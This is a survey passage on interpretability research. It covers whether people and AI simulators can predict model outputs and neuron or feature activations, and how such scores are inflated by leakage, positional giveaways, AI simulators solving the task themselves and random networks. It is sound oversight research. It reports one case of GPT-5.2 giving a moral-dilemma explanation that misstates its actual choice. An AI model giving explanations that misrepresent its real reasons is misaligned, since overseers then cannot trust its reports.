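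The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. These ratings did not predict whether the student then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People are evidently poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Chromik and colleagues have linked this kind of overconfidence to the illusion of explanatory depth.

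Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people, on heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's output. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, and after each round they predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps. There were three scenarios:

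- A network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds, people without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs. With Grad-CAM, the most helpful of six heatmap methods, people predicted 84%.
- A network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The three methods that clearly helped raised accuracy from 79% to between 82% and 86%.
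- A network confused kit foxes with red foxes, and was wrong on half of the images that participants saw. No method helped. People without heatmaps predicted 59% of its outputs, and people with them between 54% and 63%.

Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image influences the network, but not which feature of that part matters. A viewer who sees the snow highlighted has learned the rule, but one who sees a fox's ear highlighted still doesn't know whether the network responds to its shape or its width. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though with only three sets of images this is suggestive at best. A standard measure of how accurately a heatmap reflects the network did not predict whether the heatmap helped people.

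This is somewhat discouraging for oversight. Heatmaps were most useful for exposing a crude bias that researchers had deliberately built in, and they did not help people anticipate the ordinary mistakes of a good network.

### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

Someone who predicts a model well might still accept its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on how well people predict a model and catch its errors. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model that gave each fact about a flat a fixed weight.

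The four versions of the model used either two facts about a flat (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, with the weights either visible or hidden. Every participant could see all eight facts about each flat, and every version gave the same price for all but one of the flats. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

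In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten practice flats and then went through twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the price it actually gave, and estimated what the flat had really sold for. (A comparison group did without a model.) If m is the model's price, u_m is the participant's guess at it, and u_a is the participant's own estimate, then

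simulation error = |m − u_m|  
deviation = |m − u_a|

A small simulation error means the participant can simulate the model. A small deviation means the participant follows the model, which is sensible when the model is right and harmful when it is badly wrong.

The last two flats tested whether people would notice the model's errors. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the invented flat $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom, although a third bathroom is of little use in a one-bedroom flat.

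As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model simulated it best. Showing the weights was not enough by itself, since people who saw the weights of the eight-fact model simulated worst. But better simulation did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary flats, people with the small visible model followed it no more closely than people with the large hidden one, even though everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. On the two-bathroom flat, the two groups deviated from the model about equally, but people who saw the weights estimated the sale price less accurately, and people without any model estimated it most accurately.

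The next three experiments looked for the reason:

- The second, with 750 people, divided all prices by ten to bring them into line with the rest of the United States. The results were the same.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of all twelve flats before they encountered the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. Visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes.
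- The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-fact model and left out the simulation step. People who saw the weights again corrected the mistakes less. For some participants, the researchers added a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and it made no significant difference whether they could see the weights.

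Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, meaning that people busy with a table of weights may not notice that the flat is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people who simulated the model well had just written down its inflated price. People who couldn't see the model's weights often guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this wrong guess gave them a better starting point. If so, simulating the model well made its mistake harder to correct. But anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation, because showing the weights also did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody simulated the model.

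These results are strong evidence that being able to simulate a model is not enough to detect its failures. Someone who knows that a bathroom adds $350,000 has the information to see why the invented flat is overpriced, but they still have to notice that it has only one bedroom. The evidence does not refute the weaker claim that simulatability is a sign of understanding. The researchers compared groups and did not report whether the individuals who simulated best were better or worse at correcting mistakes. They also inferred detection from price estimates rather than asking people to flag errors, and they tested only laypeople on a single kind of model.

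The same paper even provides some evidence that transparency helps people anticipate failures. The researchers chose the two odd flats after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, the researchers had a reason to look for inputs on which the model would fail.

### Prediction tasks and real decisions

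A related worry is that prediction tasks force people to pay attention to explanations they would otherwise skip. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs of meals in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. A pretend AI, which was right about 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

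In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanations and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. They scored 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations, about what the AI would have scored by itself.

When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar meals, but only 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. A researcher who had run only the prediction task would have concluded that the choice of explanation makes no difference to an overseer. The estimates are rough because each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but a near-identical repeat of the experiments gave the same main results.

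People's preferences were also misleading. Most people in the prediction task preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but most who made real decisions preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that ingredient lists take more effort to check, so people who are free to ignore them tend to accept the recommendation instead. When another 11 people thought aloud while making real decisions, most preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because having to talk about the explanations made them read them.

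Together with the finding about flats, this makes it risky to treat a simulation score as a measure of how well somebody will catch errors. The score measures what people can do with an explanation while they are concentrating on it, and an overseer with many cases to review may not be concentrating on it at all.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

A simulation score can also be too high because the explanation contains the model's output. Suppose a model must say whether a sentence about a dog in a park contradicts "the animal is indoors", and explains its answer with "this is a contradiction because the dog is outside". A simulator who reads the explanation can name the model's answer without learning anything about how the model works.

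Researchers can avoid this with heatmaps by removing them before the test, as Colin and colleagues did. It is harder to avoid when the test includes a written explanation of the output that the simulator has to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that even good explanations usually leak. Given only an explanation written by a person, an AI simulator could work out the answer about 85% of the time for multiple-choice questions about common sense and about 97% of the time for pairs of sentences like the one above.

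Their remedy is to score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. An explanation leaks if the simulator can name the model's output from the explanation without seeing the input. Within each group, they calculate how much the explanation adds:

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the plain average of the two gains:

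LAS = ½ (gain for non-leaking explanations + gain for leaking explanations)

For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 80 leak. For those 80, the simulator's correct predictions rise from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, they fall from 10 to 8, a loss of 10 points. Overall, correct predictions rise from 70 to 88, which makes the explanations look very useful. The adjusted score still counts the leaking explanations but gives the two groups equal weight, so it is only (25 − 10) / 2, or 7.5 points.

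Adjusting for leakage can completely change how helpful explanations appear. On the sentence pairs, the simulator correctly predicted 94% of one model's outputs when it had that model's explanations, but the explanations' adjusted score was −16, mainly because those that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator. Explanations written by people scored +4 on the same task and +15 on the common-sense questions.

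Three of the researchers also took the simulator's role on 600 items. They agreed fairly well with the AI simulator on whether an explanation leaked (a correlation of 0.53), but much less on whether it helped (0.29). Other people who rated the explanations for quality tended to prefer the ones that leaked, and their ratings had no clear relationship with the adjusted score.

### Language models that explain themselves

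Language models can explain their own answers in words, and researchers now mostly test these explanations by counterfactual simulation. This avoids the most obvious kind of leakage, because the simulator already knows the answer to the original question and has to predict the answer to a different one. How accurately an explanation lets someone make such predictions is its counterfactual simulatability. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*:

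- Precision is how often the model's answers match what a reader of the explanation expects, counting only the questions for which the explanation gives the reader an expectation.
- Generality is how varied those questions are. It is high if they have little in common with each other.

Suppose a shop's chatbot refunds a kettle and explains that it grants all refunds requested within 30 days. This explanation is fairly general because a customer can also apply it to other products, such as coats and books. If the chatbot then refuses a third of those refunds, the explanation's precision is only two thirds. The explanation "I refund blue kettles bought on a Tuesday" might be perfectly precise, but it would be of little use to an overseer because it covers so few purchases.

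*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-explanations help predict a model's answers. The researchers tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two respects, such as the patient's age. They kept the cases similar because the answer to a more distant question can depend on beliefs the explanation doesn't mention. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, the explanation doesn't show whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

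Five AI models, including some of the 18, acted as simulators. They saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

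If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 points. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%.

Much of this gain has little to do with self-knowledge, because a simulator can get most of the useful information from any capable model that gives the same answer. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the normalised gain was only about two to four percentage points lower. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 36% to 32%. The remaining difference suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

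Although explanations helped on average, between about 6% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers the car should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An overseer who believed the explanation would have confidently predicted the wrong choice. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6% on average, compared with 43% on diabetes.

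*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of this kind overlook the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness for two models. A simulator that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved normalised gains of 78% and 91%, while the real simulators achieved about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall from 100% in one model and a seventh in the other. The rest must come from the explanations or from the simulators' use of them.

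All of Mayne and colleagues' simulators were AI models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (actually GPT-4) and a follow-up question, and predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up. Explanations made their predictions more accurate. Explanations also helped two AI simulators, by about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger one, which was already more accurate without them and had less room to improve. The gain therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of an explanation, because it also depends on who reads it.

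The form of the explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested how well GPT-5-mini could predict three small models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages when given different explanations. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, a short justification written after the answer added 3 to 4, and naming the most influential word added almost nothing. In Hong and Roth's study, however, justifications written after the answer were about as useful as step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking probably depends on the task.

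Again, much of the benefit wasn't specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points. A simulator who reads good reasoning about a passage understands the passage better, and can then guess what any competent model would say about it.

### AI simulators that solve the task themselves

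That kind of guessing is a serious problem for tests that use AI simulators in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended ConSim, a test that Poché and colleagues published a year earlier. In ConSim, an AI simulator predicts the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that infers people's professions from short biographies. The simulator may first read an explanation of the classifier in terms of concepts, along with examples of its outputs. The new study added two other kinds of explanation and tried four simulators.

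Explanations made only a small difference for three of the simulators, and the fourth did not show even this small benefit. Meanwhile, simulators that received nothing but a description of the task and the names of the classes agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. If q is the share of the classifier's errors that the simulator reproduced, a score of 70% requires

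½ × 1 + ½ × q ≥ 0.7

so q must be at least 0.4. The simulators reproduced at least 40% of the errors without having seen a single output of the classifier, presumably because the same texts confuse both.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the review's correct label, whatever else was in the prompt, although the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. The quality of the explanation also hardly seemed to matter. For a classifier that distinguished dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method explained the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The average score was 71% with both methods.

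Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations change their predictions only a little. Explanations helped more clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not rely on knowing the answer.

ConSim originally replaced class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a simulator had to learn from the explanations which class was which. But this brings back the leakage problem. The researchers tested an explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It beat every genuine method, although it contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions. They recommend including such an explanation as a warning sign in every test with hidden names, along with more of the classifier's errors and several different simulators. AI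 simulators that score component labels may use other shortcuts.

Mayne and colleagues compared the same simulators with and without explanations, so the simulators' prior knowledge is less likely to account for their results. Without such a comparison, a high score from an AI simulator is weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

### Explaining why a model did something

Counterfactual predictions also matter for diagnosis, which depends on knowing what would have prevented a mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, tries different edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs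 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at each of up to 32 tokens. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions for either model, and this held for agents from three companies.

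The tools changed the agents' predictions, improving some and worsening others. The problem was that they showed what was active but not what caused the behaviour. One of the other tools, which describes activations in sentences, stated a causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Knowing that a feature for "maximum and minimum" is active next to a wrong answer doesn't tell someone whether the feature caused the error. This is direct evidence that labelled features don't automatically help anyone diagnose ordinary behaviour, although these agents were AI models and people might do better. Tools of this kind have also helped agents uncover hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

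Training the model to predict itself worked better. After Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments, the models became much better at judging which edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of conversation they had not trained on. Training them to write explanations produced mixed results. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts had found a similar limit in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). According to Karvonen and colleagues, Hase and Potts's method gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. When researchers plant a hint, there is one likely cause and they already know it, whereas an overseer diagnosing a real failure usually has to consider several possible causes without knowing which is responsible.

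Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction task has no practical use in itself, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Developers can often do this. The agents in the study were not allowed to run such tests or alter the model's activations, since this would have given away the answer. The study therefore provides no evidence about the fourth oversight task, intervening with a known effect. Nor do the other experiments on whole models, because nobody in them had to predict the effect of changing a component.

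## How is the predictability of a component scored?

Predictions about a component are easier to score than predictions about a whole model, because the right answer is a list of numbers that researchers can record. An AI model usually makes the predictions, and most methods now in use derive from one that OpenAI introduced in 2023.

### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to label the neurons of GPT-2 and to test the labels. Their method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in a set of course notes:

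1. The researchers run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and pick the 20 on which a neuron is most active. GPT-4 reads these passages, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some passages without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This number is the simulation score.

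If a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for a useless one. Suppose a neuron fires on words for debts, but GPT-4 has given it the broader label "money". In the invented sentence "The bank refused my loan today", with one token per word, the simulator predicts activity at both "bank" and "loan", but the neuron fires only at "loan".

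| Token | a | p | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| bank | 0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| refused | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| my | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| loan | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| today | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The real activations average 1 and the predicted ones average 2. The products of their paired deviations from these averages add up to 24. The squared deviations add up to 30 for the real activations and 48 for the predicted ones, so r = 24 / √(30 × 48), or about 0.63. Without the false alarm at "bank", the score would have been 1. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their scale.

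A real test pools the tokens of several passages. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random passages might not contain any activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the neuron. This mixture makes the test practical, but it is quite unlike the text a model normally processes.

Of the 307,200 labels that OpenAI published, over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, though its labels improved when it had to think of possible counterexamples and revise them. Scores also fell steeply as the model under study got larger. Part of the trouble was probably the choice of neurons as the unit. When the researchers searched for directions in one layer that were easy to label, the average score was 0.72, compared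 with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. (The search adjusted each direction to raise this very score, so the comparison flatters the directions.)

OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied a stricter test, which requires a neuron to fire on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. By this test, even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

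### Yes-or-no tests

A simulation score can be high even if the label is too broad, as "money" was for the debt neuron. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source AI tools, describes a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" would predict every real activation, but also many that never happen. The label "*stop* after *don't*" would predict only real activations but miss every "won't stop".

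Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the component active that the simulator predicts correctly, and specificity is the share of cases with it inactive that the simulator predicts correctly. The broad label is sensitive but not specific, and the reverse is true of the narrow one.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the question of how active a feature is with the question of whether it is active at all. They argued that this loses little, because a feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of the variation in its activation is between zero and not zero. They proposed two tests that have since become common:

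- In detection, the simulator reads a label and several whole passages, and says which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some of their tokens marked, and the simulator says whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires.

Detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and they catch different mistakes. A label that names the right word but omits the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. A label that describes the right kind of passage but names the wrong word can still pass detection.

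Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

EleutherAI used balanced accuracy because its tests contained 50 active examples of each feature and only 20 inactive ones. A simulator that always answered "active" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ (1 + 0), or 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The choice of inactive examples matters more than the formula. Test software usually picks them at random, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the word "stop". The simulator can correctly reject such a passage with either the broad label or the exact one. EleutherAI acknowledged that random examples are a weak test for this reason, and suggested using passages that activate similar features instead.

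### Labels and features that miss cases

Narrow labels often result from how researchers choose examples. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages with the strongest activations, its labels were more specific but less sensitive than labels based on a wider range of passages, and they missed weak activations in particular. A test on only the strongest activations would not have revealed this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most studies with human judges test only those.

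A feature can also miss cases, even if its label accurately describes the text that activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Every text that activates it may be a harmful request, yet it may fail to activate on many other harmful requests. Such a feature is specific but insensitive.

Feature sensitivity is the share of texts matching a feature's label on which the feature fires. This is roughly the reverse of a simulator's sensitivity, which is the share of the feature's activations that the simulator predicts. If feature sensitivity is low, a simulator that relies on the label will often predict activations that don't occur.

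To measure how predictable a feature is, Tian and colleagues showed an AI model 15 passages that activate the feature and had it write ten similar ones. They left out the feature's label so that a bad label could not distort the result. They counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Their main test used an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with a conventional score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. These percentages are small, but the researchers had already excluded about four fifths of their sample, mostly features that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passage was cut short. They suspect that this favoured simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

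A conventional score can miss this problem because of the passages it uses. The score in this study came from *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, which gives the simulator ten random passages and four that activate the feature. A simulator can misjudge one of the 14 passages and still score at least 0.9. Since the random passages are seldom related to the label, the simulator is rarely tested on a passage that fits the label but does not activate the feature.

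One known cause of low sensitivity is that features overlap. If an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the training penalty on active features is lower when only the algebra feature activates on a passage about algebra. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on such passages, even though its label covers them.

People would probably not have foreseen these gaps. In a blinded check, human judges compared texts with passages known to activate a feature. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from those passages, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the feature as an alarm, because people usually can't tell the cases it misses from the ones it catches.

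### Scoring well without reading the label

A simulator's score is evidence about a label only if the simulator has to use the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a simulator can pass many published tests without the label. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 random GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels and scores for features.

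The way the software builds the examples reveals the answer. Each passage is 17 tokens long. For an active example, the software cuts the passage around the token with the highest activation, so this token is nearly always the ninth, and the software marks it. For an inactive example, the software marks other tokens, almost never the ninth. Chen's rule answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. It used neither the label nor the words of the passage, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the AI simulators, which had read both.

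The exact size of this gap is uncertain. Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens the software marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the code and infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive examples fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the AI simulators in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could be chance. But inactive examples have more marks than active ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average, and a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

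Other test sets have giveaways of their own. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in inactive examples, and a rule that checks this position reached 0.978. OpenAI's data from 2023 lists the five passages that most activate each neuron first. On a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4 had managed 0.160 with the labels. (GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it cannot have exploited it.)

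AI simulators may not rely on these giveaways. Chen found 16 examples per simulator in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, and the simulators got most of them right, but 16 examples are too few to settle the matter. Chen also tested what a model could learn from such data. A small model trained to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 with labels, and the same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

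To test whether simulators use labels, Chen took 49 features and cut new passages at random points, so that a token's position would not help predict the feature's activation. On these passages, no single position rule scored above 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both simulators therefore use the labels, although neither predicts the activations very accurately.

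Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's passages, compared with 0.331 on the new ones. The missing giveaway may explain part of the drop, but the new passages were also longer and included more random text. Features that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other (rank correlation 0.73), so Chen did not find that the giveaways change which features appear most predictable.

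Chen recommends that every score be reported alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label, much as Poché and colleagues recommend testing an explanation that only names the class. If that rule scores 0.97, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is little evidence of whether the label is accurate, though it would look like good evidence without the comparison.

### The same feature with a different score

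Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the component. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time and measured how consistent the scores were:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

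The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between runs. A reliability near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score, while a reliability near 0 means the differences between features are no larger than the noise. The researchers count reliability below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. Each table cell lists the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
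|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature that fires only on computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two general collections of web text, and differences in the type of text can't explain variation between random draws from the same collection. With simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance.

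Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four collections of text, which hid the rises and falls in the scores of individual features. Researchers often use average scores to compare autoencoder designs, and here the design affected the scores less than the other choices combined.

Low reliability could mean that the features are about equally easy to predict, rather than that the scores are mostly noise. Chen's rankings were also much steadier, perhaps because each feature kept the same label throughout. Still, an overseer who wants to use one particular feature as a warning sign needs to know how predictable that feature is, and one good score from a single draw of examples is weak evidence of that.

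### Good scores for an untrained network

A score could be stable and free of giveaways and still reflect something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of several Pythia models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had an AI model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from the randomised models scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

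Scores were close to chance when the researchers entered a word into the network as a fresh set of random numbers each time it occurred, so the test does not give everything a high score. In an ordinary randomised network, a word always enters as the same set of numbers. The random weights scramble these numbers in the same way each time, so the autoencoder can still find a direction that responds to one word.

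One feature in an untrained Pythia model fires on the word "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. Anyone given the label "the word *papers*" could predict very well when it fires. Features like this were typical of the randomised networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features also had accurate labels. The average score doesn't reflect this difference in breadth.

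Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. But Heap and colleagues' result is a problem for the view that simulatability is enough for the understanding an overseer needs. An untrained language model produces gibberish, so a person who could predict hundreds of its features would know which words each one responds to, but nothing about how a model comes to give a good answer or a bad one.

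### From an AI simulator to a human overseer

How well these scores apply to people depends on how well AI simulators stand in for them. Bills and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might write labels that another copy of GPT-4 could use but people could not understand. They paid contractors to evaluate labels, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred those with higher scores. In the same experiments, larger AI models were better simulators, but none had reached human performance. This was in 2023, and today's models may well do better.

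Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described what activated the corresponding features in about 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so labels that people find accurate tend to score higher. But people can approve of a label without being able to use it. In the experiments on whole models, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor indicator of whether it had helped them predict.

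Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, come closer to a direct comparison. They regard AI judges as valid only to the extent that the judges agree with people, so they gave both the same task. The judge sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and picks out the one that does not. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of the human judges, who mostly did somewhat better. This is good evidence that AI models and people find the same features easy. However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, who examine features professionally, and the task did not require anyone to use a label.

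A high score from an AI simulator shows at most that the label contains information about when the component fires on text like the test passages. It shows this only if the simulator did much worse with shuffled labels and better than any rule that ignores the label. In that case, a person who understands the label could probably use it too. But the simulator deals with one label at a time, while an overseer may see dozens of active features at once.

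## How well can people predict when a component is active?

People can usually tell which of two very different images activates a component of an image-recognition network. They do much worse when the images are less extreme, or when they have to say which part of an image matters. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks that process images, so it is uncertain how far it applies to language models.

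### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of channels in Inception v1, the network with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in an image, and its activation is the average over all positions.

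In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one that strongly activates the channel and one that activates it very little, and the participant had to pick the first kind. There were no labels, so participants had to work out what the nine strongly activating images had in common.

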